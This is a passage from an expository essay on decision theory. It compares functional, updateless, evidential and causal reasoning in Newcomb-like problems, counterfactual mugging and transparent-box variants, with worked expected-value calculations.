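or when m is above 0.001. If she has some chance w of winning even when the guesses don't depend on her algorithm, perhaps because she half remembers an old habit, playing scores 1,000,000 × (m + (1 − m)w) and she needs an even smaller m.

The break-even point in Newcomb's problem is similar. Suppose the predictor is right with probability p if he modelled her algorithm, and otherwise his forecast doesn't depend on its output. Taking one box then scores higher than taking both by

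1,000,000 × m × (2p − 1) − 1,000

With p at 0.99, she takes one box if m is above about 0.00102. With the smaller prizes and 60% accuracy of Koberinski and colleagues' personality tester, m would have to be above 0.25. She does not expect m to be that high for a questionnaire, so she takes both boxes.

### Particles that nobody programmed

The laboratory version of the game has no maker. Under superdeterminism, the particles' hidden variables are correlated in advance with Alice's choices of measurement, but nothing has modelled her reasoning, so it is unclear what FDT should recommend.

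She could treat the hidden variables like Fred's gene. They accompany her choice because of how the universe began, so she holds them fixed and, with no favourite list, expects an F of about 2. Yudkowsky and Soares let their agent smoke because the cancer does not evaluate her future decisions before it appears. This reasoning supports holding the hidden variables fixed, since particles don't evaluate future decisions either. But a superdeterminist might hold that the laws of physics tie the hidden variables to whatever measurement she makes. Imagining another choice with the same hidden variables may then be as wrong as imagining one calculator changing without the other. The definition of logical dependence fits the first view better, because the particles don't compute her decision function in any obvious sense. It doesn't settle the matter, because superdeterminism as Cavalcanti describes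 it leaves open what maintains the correlation.

If she is certain of superdeterminism, she can let m be her probability that the hidden variables depend on her algorithm in the relevant way, and the break-even point is again 0.001. If she is 99% sure of nonlocal causation and gives superdeterminism the remaining 1%, her uncertainty about m matters only when the sure payment is large, because playing scores about 990,000 + 10,000m. She turns down Bob's $995,000, for example, only if m is above one half.

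### If the function had given another output

To compare outputs, an agent who follows FDT must score some that her algorithm does not give. Suppose Alice's algorithm, run on her inputs, outputs the alternating list. That it does so is a matter of logic, like the fact that 6288 + 1048 = 7336. To score going home, she has to suppose that the same algorithm gives a different output on the same inputs, which is impossible. A conditional that starts from such a supposition is a *logical counterfactual*. CDT does not require one here, because Alice only has to suppose that her finger presses another button, which is logically possible.

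Yudkowsky and Soares consider the lack of a good account of these conditionals the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They looked at an alternative in which the agent imagines using a different algorithm. But the predictor modelled her actual algorithm, so she would also have to imagine him predicting as if that algorithm behaved like the replacement, which raises the same difficulty. They instead make the graph G an input to the formula, so somebody has to draw the arrows from D before anyone can use it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has worked out how to find the arrows for causal dependence by observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has done this for other kinds of dependence, and that it may be the largest open problem for FDT.

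They nevertheless describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about the possibility that the twin prime conjecture is false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. And an agent only needs to know how a prediction of her act would change if her algorithm's output changed, which doesn't require a theory of every impossible supposition.

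The comparison with mathematicians holds at the start of Alice's deliberation, when she doesn't know her output, just as they don't know whether the conjecture is true. By the end, though, she is almost sure that she will play, and she still has to work out what would happen if she went home.

While she is still uncertain what her algorithm will output, she could condition on each possible output, as an evidential reasoner conditions on each act. Some functional decision theorists hope to define FDT this way. But if the gene in Fred's case inclines people towards a way of deciding, learning that his algorithm outputs "smoke" would be evidence that he has the gene. He would then abstain again, a result that FDT was partly meant to avoid.

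In the LessWrong post *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, jessicata (2026) argues that the difficulty is philosophical after all. She starts from a mathematical theory, such as Peano arithmetic, that can prove every true statement about what a program returns on a given input. A "computational logical counterfactual" supposes something false about a program, for instance that it returns 1 when it returns 0. She thinks no such counterfactuals exist. FDT needs them, so she concludes that it is ill-defined and that nobody can formalise it adequately. She criticises the formula with the do operator, and exempts TDT, updateless decision theory and the version that conditions on outputs.

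The marble game shows why ordinary logic can't tell FDT what would follow if an algorithm gave a different output. If Alice's algorithm outputs the alternating list, one can prove in arithmetic that it does. Adding the assumption that it outputs "go home" then creates a contradiction, from which one can prove anything, including that all the maker's guesses are red and that they are all green. To get a usable answer, Alice must give up some of the truths that conflict with the assumption and keep the others.

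Suppose the maker rewrote her program to make it faster, and can prove that the new version always gives the same output as the old one. If Alice keeps that proof when she imagines her own output being different, the new program's output must change too. If she instead keeps the result of tracing the new program line by line, its output stays the same and she must give up the proof. Both facts are equally true in arithmetic, so there is no arithmetical reason to give up one rather than the other. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* raises the related objection that, although logicians have ways to model impossible suppositions, FDT makes its changes at a high level without specifying what depends on what.

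One reply is to leave the agent out of the model. transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court*, defends this with a parable about a robot that launches pizzas through the asteroid belt and guarantees the shortest route. A pizza takes an hour, and the customer sues, using a simulation of the launch to show that another route would have taken 15 minutes. The robot objects that a complete simulation would include the robot, whose programming never picks that route, so no accurate simulation could contain the shorter flight. The judge accepts the customer's simulation, which leaves the robot out. Delivery robots also leave themselves out of the simulations they plan with, because a robot that simulates everything sees only itself starting another simulation, and so on until the memory runs out.

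That is a good defence of saying what would have happened if a deterministic agent had acted differently, but it suits CDT better than FDT. The pizza simulation can leave the robot out because nothing along the route has modelled the robot, whereas Alice's model has to include a maker who ran her algorithm. She can remove the algorithm from her own head and from the maker's computer, and put the same output in both places. To do this, she must already know which processes to replace, and the rewritten program shows that this can be the point in dispute.

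A correspondent of MIRI suggested viewing FDT as a better way to describe problems with good predictors. On this view, the older theories go wrong because people don't describe these problems as choices between outputs of an algorithm. The arrows from D are then part of the problem statement. If the problem specifies that the maker ran an exact copy, it also specifies the arrow, and Alice can calculate without a general theory of logical counterfactuals. jessicata could still object that nothing makes the arrow correct. Outside invented problems, nobody supplies the graph, so an agent who doesn't know what the maker did has to decide for herself where the arrows go.

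### When is it the same function?

Even with a theory of logical counterfactuals, an agent would need to know which processes compute her function. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that a full statement of FDT will also require a theory of "algorithmic similarity".

In mathematics, two programs compute the same function if they return the same output for every possible input. Hardly any predictor meets this standard. He needs to match the agent only on the problem in front of her, and may be nothing like her on others. But matching her on one problem is not enough, since a predictor who forecasts one box for everybody is right about every one-boxer, though his forecast doesn't depend on anyone's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares place their predictor somewhere between these extremes. He has an accurate mental representation of the agent's decision function but does not literally run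 it. They don't give a test for how accurate the representation must be.

Two makers of marble boxes can have the same record but use different methods. One runs an exact copy of Alice and reverses 29% of its presses at random. The other runs a cruder program that resembles her reasoning and matches her choices at 71% of the boxes. An evidential Alice treats them alike. A functional Alice plays against the exact copy, but with the cruder program she must decide what it would have done if her own algorithm had produced a different list. Its output might have stayed the same because it is a different program, or partly changed because it shares many of her steps.

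The game-show oracle asks only whether the contestant studies philosophy. Its rule relies on philosophy students taking both boxes, which they do largely because they accept the dominance argument. Whether the oracle is predicting from a trait or from the contestant's algorithm depends on how that algorithm is described. If it is everything that goes on in her head, the oracle has never modelled it, and FDT recommends taking both boxes. If it is only the short argument that settles her choice, many students have run it before her and the oracle has seen its output, so FDT may recommend taking one box. Both descriptions fit the same person with the same thoughts, so FDT has no definite answer for her unless something favours one description over the other.

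This vagueness matters little when the prize is much larger than the safe payment. In the marble-boxes game, the player only has to decide whether m is above 0.001, and even a slight chance that the maker's program counts as hers is enough for that. The vagueness would matter a good deal if the safe payment were half the prize.

### Learning the link from experience

An agent might instead learn how her behaviour correlates with other people's, without first classifying their algorithms. At Google, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) developed a mathematical theory of such agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. A standard learning agent predicts how the world will respond to its acts and treats its own policy as outside that world. The agents in this theory also predict their own acts. Each of their hypotheses describes a whole universe containing the agent, its surroundings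 and any other agents, and they revise the probabilities of these hypotheses as they observe their own and others' acts.

These agents' beliefs about themselves are therefore linked to their beliefs about others. If two agents come from the same base model, or have separately found similar solutions to a task, what one does is evidence of what the other will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy, such an agent expects the copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates, and neither needs to read the other's source code.

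A small calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how the learning might go with the payoffs of the twin dilemma. Let s be the agent's probability that the other player always chooses as she does. Otherwise, she thinks, the other player is as likely to cooperate as to defect whatever she does. Cooperating then scores higher than defecting by

s × 999,000 − (1 − s) × 1,000 = 1,000,000s − 1,000

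so she cooperates when s is above 0.001. Suppose she begins with s at 0.0001 and has watched both of them face other problems with two options each. Every match doubles the odds that the other player always chooses as she does, because an unrelated player would match her only half the time. After four matches in a row s is about 0.0016 and she cooperates. After ten it is about 9%.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents' predictions converge on the truth if the agents' initial hypotheses include the true universe. This condition is hard to meet when the universe contains other agents who are predicting them in turn. Their idealised agent meets it by considering every computable universe, and it gives simpler universes a higher starting probability. Universes with similar agents are simpler to describe, since one description can serve for several agents. The agent therefore expects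 some similarity from the start. Meulemans and colleagues measure this similarity by how much shorter a joint description of two agents' programs is than two separate ones. This measure allows for degrees of similarity, whereas the FDT formula needs someone to decide whether to draw an arrow.

These agents don't need logical counterfactuals, because they reason evidentially, scoring each act by what they expect to see if they perform it. That exposes them to a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares raise against EDT. An agent chooses between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray reverses her choice, and she then needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. If she is almost certain that she will take the $1, taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has struck her, and she expects to end up $900 poorer. So she takes the $1, as she predicted. A functional reasoner takes the $100, because in her model her algorithm's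 output has no effect on cosmic rays.

In the marble-boxes game, an agent who has learned from many games that the maker's guesses correlate with her presses will play whether the maker ran a copy of her or measured her brain, because her record of wins would look the same in both cases. A functional reasoner with the same record would still want to know how the maker made his guesses. She would turn down the $1,000 only if there were some chance that he had run her algorithm or that she had another way to win.

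## Choosing a policy from the prior

An agent who learns from experience revises her probabilities after every observation and decides with the revised ones. An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) instead picks the policy that looks best from her prior and follows it whatever she later observes. This makes no difference in the original Newcomb's problem, but it matters when she observes that she has already lost.

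### A coin that has already landed

The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have handed over $100 on tails. On tails, Omega asks her for the $100. She first hears of the game when Omega tells her that the coin landed tails and makes this request. She will never see Omega again.

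Once she knows about the tails, paying scores −100 and refusing scores 0, by both the evidential and the causal formula. Before the toss, the scores were

pay if asked: ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950

refuse if asked: 0

and an updateless agent goes by these, so she pays. Omega need not be nearly as good as Nesov makes it. If its forecast is right with probability a for payers and refusers alike, paying scores 5,000a − 50 and refusing scores 5,000(1 − a), so paying wins when a is above 0.505.

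Nesov rules out two easy ways of justifying the payment. The agent cannot sign a contract in advance, because she learns of the game too late. She also cannot argue that another version of her is collecting the $10,000 in another branch of reality, because Nesov supposes that the coin lands tails in practically all branches.

Evidential and causal reasoners would both promise to pay if asked early enough. As LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains, an evidential reasoner would commit at any time before she learns how the coin landed, because she treats her decision as evidence about Omega's forecast. A causal reasoner would commit only before Omega examines her. After that she refuses to commit, even if she hasn't heard the result, because a promise can no longer affect the forecast. Both procedures are *dynamically inconsistent*, meaning that an agent who follows either one would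 sometimes commit to an act that she won't choose when the time comes. An agent who follows UDT acts as though she had already made every commitment she would have wanted to make.

A causal reasoner might still pay if she suspected that she was the copy inside Omega's simulation. If c is her probability of being the copy, and she wants the original to have the money, she pays when 10,000c is more than 100(1 − c), which means when c is above 1/101. UDT recommends that she pay even if she is certain that she is the original.

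### An output for every input

*Timeline of decision theory* dates Nesov's problem to March 2009 and the first description of UDT to August of that year. The description is in Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which doesn't yet use the name UDT. Yudkowsky had not published his timeless decision theory, so Dai put together an alternative from ideas people were discussing on LessWrong.

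Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S, which has access to its own source code. S receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Dai treats the physical universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. If S returns Y on input X, then every part of the program that calls S with X gets Y. If another subroutine always gives the same output as S, the choice of Y settles that subroutine's output too. S estimates how a program would run after each possible output by using what Dai calls its "mathematical intuition", but he leaves open how this intuition works.

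McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out the formula for this first version, UDT1:

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Here E is a complete history of all the programs the agent cares about, and U(E) is its value to her. M(X, Y, E) is the probability, according to her mathematical intuition, that E is the true history if S returns Y on input X. She returns the output with the highest score.

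This formula keeps the histories that conflict with X. When Omega announces tails, the histories in which the coin landed heads still have a weight of one half, and in those histories Omega's forecast depends on what S returns given the input "tails". S can ignore any program that never calls S with X and doesn't otherwise depend on the output, because that program adds the same amount to every score.

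That is why an updateless agent behaves like an ordinary learner most of the time. Dai's example is an urn with five red balls and five white ones. An AI has to give the probability of red before each draw, and a scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. If the first ball is red, its best answer for the second is 4/9, the same answer updating would give. The algorithm reaches 4/9 without updating, because it receives the input "red" only in runs where the first ball is red.

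### When the outputs have to fit together

In February 2010 Dai published a problem that UDT1 gets wrong. Omega copies an agent and gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

The copy with number 1 has to work out what her choosing A implies about the other copy. If she thinks it implies that the other also chooses A, then by symmetry her choosing B implies that the other chooses B, and both options are worth nothing. If she thinks it implies that the other chooses B, then both options are worth $10 and she may as well take A. But the copy with number 2 reasons the same way and also takes A.

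Dai's revised version, UDT1.1, has each copy set her number aside and compare complete policies first.

| If the number is 1 | If the number is 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Both copies run the same calculation and so break the tie between the last two rows in the same way. Each then looks up the entry for her own number. McAllister writes the new score as

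EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

where f is a policy and M(f, E) is the prior probability that E is the true history if the agent's algorithm implements f. The agent finds the policy with the highest score and returns whatever it assigns to her input. She needs to do the calculation only once.

A UDT1 agent could pass Dai's test if its designer gave it a mathematical intuition that already predicts that copy 1 will take A and copy 2 will take B, but then the designer has chosen the policy. LessWrong describes a similar case with one agent. She sees how a coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if she would have chosen differently had it landed the other way. Under UDT1 she may take the $10 if her prior makes it likely that she would take $10 in the other case, while under UDT1.1 she takes the $20.

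Comparing policies coordinates agents only if they run the same program. If Omega had labelled the copies with a spade and a club and given them different programs, the two programs might have listed the symbols in different orders. In the marble game, a maker who knows only that Alice follows UDT, and not what her program is, may be able to work out that she will play, but not which list she will use.

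### What a policy is evidence of

Alice's possible policies in the marble game are to go home or to play a particular balanced list. Comparing them from the prior doesn't determine what she should do, because each policy's score depends on M(f, E), and UDT doesn't specify how the policy f is related to the guesses in the boxes.

LessWrong describes Dai's version of UDT as closer to EDT because it conditions on the policy, whereas TDT and FDT intervene on an algorithm's output. Alice's policy in this game is a single act, so conditioning on the policy gives the same verdict as conditioning on the act, and the same holds for reasoning from logical dependence. If the maker ran a copy of her, she plays under either method. If he measured her brain volume and she has no favourite list, she plays only if she conditions. So only the version of UDT that conditions plays the marble game in both cases.

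Meulemans and colleagues make the dependence precise by calling a prior *decoupled* if it treats the agent's policy and her environment as independent, so that the probability of any combination is the product of the separate probabilities. With a single box, if red and green are equally likely both for Alice's press and for the maker's guess, a decoupled prior gives "she presses red and he guessed red" a probability of ½ × ½ = 0.25. For a maker who is right 71% of the time, the figure should be about 0.354. An agent with a decoupled prior learns nothing about the guesses from her policy, so conditioning on her policy gives the same answer as holding the guesses fixed.

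Alice has also watched the show, and an updateless Alice doesn't revise her prior when she sees players win, but her policy can depend on whether they do. Suppose that before she saw any episodes she gave a probability of 0.01 that the boxes can predict, and that players win on television only if they can. Always playing scores about $10,000, and always going home scores $1,000. Playing only if she has seen players win scores about $10,990, because she also gets the $1,000 in the worlds where the boxes can't predict. She follows this policy, so she plays after seeing the winners.

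Even if Fred conditions on his choice, he gets a different answer to the smoking problem when he chooses a policy than when he chooses an act. If the gene works only by producing a craving, the craving is an input to his policy, so the policy itself is no evidence of the gene. "Smoke if I have the craving" then beats "never smoke" by the probability of having the craving times the value of the pleasure, which is 1. Fred reaches the same result as the tickle defence without updating on the craving. If the gene instead affects how he decides, it still influences the policy itself, and choosing policies doesn't help him.

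### Naming one box in a million

In Cavalcanti's variant with a million closed boxes, the predictor fills a box if he expects Alice to take only that box. If she conditions on her policy, or if he has modelled her algorithm, the policy "take only box 3679" is worth about $900,000, and so is the same policy with any other box number.

The policies of taking a particular closed box are all equally good, but drawing one at random is much worse if the predictor cannot foresee the draw. He would know that she was going to take a single closed box but not which one, so she would find the money one time in a million. Drawing at random would then be worth $1, far less than the $1,000 in the open box.

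Suppose she draws one of k boxes with equal chances, and the predictor foresees which k boxes she will draw from but not which one she will draw. Drawing scores about 900,000/k, so it beats taking the open box as long as k is below 900. But she gains nothing by randomizing, since the score is highest at k = 1. She can break the tie between boxes with any fixed rule, such as taking the lowest number, if the predictor's model of her includes the rule.

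### Plans, dispositions and resolve

Several philosophers have proposed theories that resemble UDT. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, discusses them in terms of *binding*, a term he takes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. A person binds herself if she makes sure that her later self will carry out a plan without deciding again. Nobody disputes that someone who can bind herself to taking one box before the prediction should do so. Schwarz adds that she does not decide to take one box when she reaches the table, because she is only carrying out the plan. In his view, nobody can rationally *decide* to take one box, though a rational person may end up taking one.

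In Edward McClennen's *resolute choice*, from 1990, a person carries out what she planned because she planned it, even if she would choose differently starting from scratch. This can protect certain agents from a sure loss in a series of decisions. It can't guide an agent facing Omega, however, because she had never heard of the game and had no plan to follow. Alice is in the same position when she walks into the room in Amsterdam.

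Christopher Meacham's *cohesive expected utility* (2010) scores complete plans using the agent's initial probabilities and has her do her part in the best one, even if she never actually made a plan. This is very close to UDT1.1 and leads her to pay Omega. Dai's version differs mainly in treating the agent as a program whose output may appear in several places.

In Justin Fisher's *disposition-based decision theory*, the agent asks how people who do well are disposed to act. If "doing well" is averaged over both ways the coin can land, people disposed to pay Omega do better, so the agent pays. In the marble game, people disposed to play a particular list win whether the maker ran copies of them or measured their brains. A theory that only compared how such people fare would therefore have Alice play in both cases, as does the version of UDT that conditions.

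### Whose prior?

Schwarz objects that a disposition to take one box benefits an agent only if she will meet the right kind of predictor. In his *Newcomb's Revenge*, a demon works out what the agent would do in Newcomb's original problem, and puts a million dollars in the opaque box only if she would take both boxes there. Every agent does best by taking both of the demon's boxes, but she gets only $1,000 if she would take one box in the original problem, compared with $1,001,000 if she would take both.

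An updateless agent can put both problems into her prior. Let r be the probability that she faces the demon and 1 − r the probability that she faces Newcomb's predictor, and suppose neither makes mistakes. Taking one box in Newcomb's problem then scores higher when

999,000 × (1 − r) > 1,000,000 × r

or when r is below about 0.4997. So the answer turns on which of the two is likelier, and Schwarz says that nobody knows. A reader replied that people reward trustworthy characters every day, while demons who punish them are rare. That seems right about people, but it is an empirical claim about the agent's surroundings. It doesn't come from the decision theory.

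Readers of Nesov's post had raised the same difficulty with "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If p is the prior probability of meeting No-mega rather than Omega, paying Omega scores 4,950(1 − p) and refusing scores 10,000p, so she should pay if p is below about 0.33. An agent who updates can disregard No-mega once she has met Omega, but an updateless agent can't, because No-mega's payment depends on what she does when Omega asks. She can reply that an opposite of No-mega, who rewards payers, is about as likely to exist, so the two roughly cancel. Cavalcanti made a similar reply about the universe-destroying cup of tea.

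An artificial agent could use its designer's prior, though humans have no such designer to consult. A commenter on Dai's post suggested that an algorithm should return the output its creator would have written for that input, given enough time to fill in a giant table of inputs and outputs. Before the coin toss, the creator would have written "give $100" beside Omega's request. Another reader called this "pass the buck" decision theory, which is a fair description because the creator still needs a prior.

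Someone who doesn't trust any one prior could use a set of them. The agents in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) score each policy by its expected reward in the worst environment they consider possible. The environments may depend on the policy, as the contents of the boxes do in Newcomb's problem. At each step an agent picks the policy with the highest score, draws an act from it, and updates its beliefs after the next observation. So it compares whole policies but still updates. If its set contains only one environment for each policy, the score is an ordinary expected value.

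Such caution favours risk-free options. Suppose Alice's set includes one hypothesis on which the maker's guesses depend on her policy and another on which they don't. In the worst case, playing any list is worth almost nothing, so she takes the $1,000. With a single prior, she would play if she gave the first hypothesis a probability above 0.001.

### Promises that nobody made

The person Omega asks for $100 never agreed to pay, which raises the question of why she should honour a commitment that she only would have made. One of Nesov's readers answered that, before knowing the result of the coin toss, she should want to be the sort of person who pays, and that being this sort of person means paying when Omega asks. Another reader objected that the coin has landed and paying the $100 won't improve her chances of anything. The first reader's answer does not refute this objection, but it does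 show that the person's preferences before learning the result conflict with her preferences afterwards. UDT chooses according to the earlier preferences.

The same discussion includes a more everyday version. A company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery for $100 each, and one of them must win $10,000. A householder is out, so her neighbour buys a ticket for her. It loses, and he asks for his $100. One reader who would repay him pointed out that the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But the householder also has a friendship to protect and may want similar favours in future, and neither reason applies with Omega. It is also unclear whether the neighbour would have withheld the winnings from someone who wouldn't have repaid a loss.

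A symmetrical version of the mugging is a better argument for UDT. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have given $100 had the coin landed the other way. An agent who pays in both cases is certain to gain $9,900, and one who refuses in both gains nothing. Because the payer ends up richer in the actual world, the usual complaint that she is subsidising a world that doesn't exist is much weaker.

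An evidential reasoner could get the $9,900 after updating if she is sure that she would do the same thing on heads as on tails, because paying on heads is then good evidence that she would have paid on tails. That inference is weaker if Omega asks for $100 on heads and $200 on tails, whereas the policy of always paying still guarantees at least $9,800. These cases show that updating can lose her money even when no gamble is involved. They don't show that she should pay in Nesov's original case, where paying after seeing tails really does leave her poorer.

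*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating "cooperating with your past self" as a consideration separate from decision theory, which would make the advice to pay less absurd. This helps to explain why someone might feel bound, but it doesn't give a person a reason to cooperate with her past self if she doesn't already see one.

### Acting before one has thought

Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) considers a case in which Omega tosses a coin once, then keeps returning to ask for another $100 based on that toss. An updateless agent pays every time, because from the prior, paying forever is better than refusing forever for the same reason that paying once is better than refusing once. After a thousand visits she has lost $100,000 in the only world she has seen, yet she still calculates an expected gain of $4,950 from each further payment.

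If the coin was fair, a defender can accept this. It is harder to accept if the prior was poor. If her prior gives heads a probability of h, paying has the higher expected value when 10,000h is more than 100(1 − h), so she pays whenever h is above 1/101. Suppose Omega used a digit of some long calculation instead of a coin. An agent who had not done the calculation might give each result a probability of one half. If she had thought for another minute before fixing her prior, she might have seen that the favourable result was impossible, and then she would never have paid. Her policy therefore depends on how much thinking goes into the prior, and the formula does not specify how much should.

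Demski points out that people who apply UDT usually assume that the agent's prior matches the probabilities in the problem. On the simplest reading, she comes into existence with that prior and immediately faces the problem. But a real agent has already learned a great deal, and she has not had time to consider every policy for every observation she might make.

*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) proposes a partial remedy. It distinguishes being unsure about a hypothesis from never having thought of it. When the agent becomes aware of a new possibility, she revises her prior to include it and uses the new prior to reassess her commitments. She does not revise her prior just because an observation favours a possibility she had already considered. The proposal responds to a worry that early AI systems might rush to make commitments before their rivals do, while they still understand very little.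 LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, describes the general aim as allowing some changes in the probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

Suppose Alice has decided to go home, and only then thinks of the possibility that the maker ran her algorithm. She revises her prior to give this a probability of 0.01. Playing is now worth about $10,000, so she changes her policy and plays. Omega's victim learns about the game at the same time as she learns that the coin landed tails. If she is open-minded, she adds the game to her prior with a fair coin but leaves out the result of the toss, so she still pays.

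The remedy weakens her commitments. If Omega expects her to refuse to pay the $100 because of something she thinks of before it asks, it won't give her the $10,000 on heads. It may also be hard to say whether a given thought is a new possibility or just evidence about an old one, since finishing a long calculation arguably gives someone both.

An updateless agent might not stay updateless. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines when agents keep their properties over time, which researchers call *tiling*. Earlier work studied agents that had to prove their acts met some criterion. For those agents, Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, was an obstacle to tiling. Demski and colleagues sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of UDT.

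A bounded agent can choose the policy "think for an hour, then do what the reasoning supports" from the prior, so she need not settle everything at the start. In the marble game, Alice loses nothing by following this policy if the maker ran his copy of her for the full hour. If he stopped the copy after a minute and recorded the list it favoured then, Alice may settle on a different list after thinking for longer and lose the million.

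## When the agent can see the prediction

Alice cannot find out what the maker of the marble boxes predicted until she has pressed her buttons. Cavalcanti argues that the prediction in a Newcomb-like problem must be hidden in this way, because an agent who can read it can make it wrong by performing the other act. Even a simple machine could do this with every prediction it read.

That is why Bob's boxes destroy any marble that Alice inspects. Cavalcanti makes a related point about a well-wisher, imagined by Schlesinger in 1974, who can see into the opaque box, like Nozick's onlooker, and advises the agent to take both. He gives the same advice whether the box is full or empty, so hearing it tells her nothing about the contents. (A two-boxer can reply that the advice is good either way.)

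Cavalcanti's rule shows that nobody can announce accurate predictions to every possible agent, but it doesn't show that announced predictions must fail. Suppose a predictor tells an agent either that she will do A or that she will do B, and she has a policy for each announcement.

| Her policy | Announcements that come true |
|---|---|
| Do A whatever she hears | A |
| Do B whatever she hears | B |
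| Do what the predictor announced | A or B |
| Do the opposite | Neither |

A predictor who knows her policy can be right in every row except the last. Whether she wants to spoil the prediction depends on the payoffs, which in the marble game favor making it come true.

### Guesses written on the boxes

The calculations here are not in Cavalcanti's paper. Suppose the maker in the guessing-box model writes each guess on the outside of Alice's box. (Looking at her own two marbles would not help her, because in this model they always carry the same number, whatever the guess. The guess only affects whether Bob's two marbles match.)

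If Alice presses the colour on the label, the pair is right whatever Charlie presses. If she does this for every pair, then

F = 1 + 1 + 1 − (−1) = 4

which is the highest value possible. If she contradicts every label, F is 0 and she wins nothing.

She must still press red on exactly half of her boxes, so she may have to contradict some labels. Let g be the share of labels with the more common colour. If she follows as many labels as she can, F is 6 − 4g. She wins easily if the labels are close to evenly split, and she can expect to win as long as g is below 0.8.

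The causal Alice now plays too. Her causal expectation of F was at most 2 because she had the same beliefs about the contents of every pair. The labels give her different beliefs about different pairs, so she can choose her presses accordingly, without thinking that pressing a button affects a guess. An updateless Alice also plays, because the policy of following the labels wins for any reasonably balanced set of guesses. The maker doesn't need to be good at predicting. Even if he tossed a coin for each label, Alice would make almost all of his guesses right by following them.

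Glass boxes would have a similar effect on Cavalcanti's variant with a million closed boxes. The predictor always puts the million in one of them, so Alice could see where it was, take that box and the open one, and get $1,001,000. Every procedure recommends this, since she gets that amount whatever the predictor expected.

### Two full boxes

Decision theorists disagree about what an agent should do when she can see the prediction and would gain by contradicting it. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version of Newcomb's problem, which they credit to Gary Drescher (2006), in which both boxes are transparent. The first box holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1 million in the second only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind when she sees both boxes full. If she does see both full, she would gain $1,000 by contradicting the prediction and taking both.

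Causal and evidential reasoners who see the million both take the two boxes, because doing so brings $1,001,000 and leaving the thousand brings $1,000,000. The evidential reasoner's choice is no longer evidence about the million, because she can already see it. The predictor expects both reasoners to take both boxes, so they almost always find the second box empty and get $1,000.

An updateless agent compares policies from the prior. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the scores are as follows.

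| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

The best policy has the agent take one box when she sees the million and do what the contents suggest the predictor expected. The worst policy is Cavalcanti's spoiling rule. In the marble game, Alice still wants to follow the labels after reading them, but here an agent who has seen the million can get another $1,000 by abandoning the best policy.

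FDT gives the same answer without comparing complete policies. Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent's model a separate variable for her algorithm's output after each observation. When she sees the full box, she sets the variable for "full" and works out what the predictor would have done. If she sets it to "take both", then in the model she would probably have seen an empty box. Unlike a causal or evidential reasoner, she does not use the full box in front of her to rule that out.

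Yudkowsky and Soares say that an evidential reasoner would pay to wear a blindfold in this problem. If the predictor forecast her blindfolded choice, she would face the original Newcomb's problem, where she can expect $990,000 from taking one box. With her eyes open she can expect only $11,000, so the blindfold is worth $979,000 to her. They find it alarming that a rational agent should expect to be worse off for learning something true. A causal reasoner would not pay for the blindfold, because she would take both boxes even while wearing it.

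Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the problem with Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 on arrival. Many people think she should pay once she is safe. But she is then in the same position as the agent who sees two full boxes, since she already has the benefit and keeping the $1,000 can't take it away. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people judge the cases differently because of how the stories are told. A critic could equally say that the judgments differ because the hitchhiker has promised to pay, while the agent in front of the boxes has promised nothing.

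When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem, few of the one-boxers in his class turned out to be evidential reasoners. After some discussion, many of the one-boxers agreed that their reasons also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent. They thought that committing to taking one box would make the million likely, which is closer to the updateless argument than to the evidential one.

### What the predictor checks

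Updateless agents leave the $1,000 behind because the predictor checks what they would do on seeing a full box. Suppose it instead fills the box if it expects them to take one box on seeing it *empty*. The best policy is then to take both boxes if the second is full and one if it is empty. With 99% accuracy this scores

0.99 × 1,001,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,990

whereas taking one box in either case scores 990,000. An updateless agent who sees two full boxes now takes both, as a causal reasoner would. The spoiling rule, which was the worst policy before, has become the best.

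So describing the predictor as "right about what she will do" isn't enough. If it has to forecast her actual choice and then show her the forecast, no forecast it shows her will be correct if she follows the spoiling rule. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this by having it forecast how she would respond to one particular observation, which it can get right even if she never makes that observation.

### A bomb in the left-hand box

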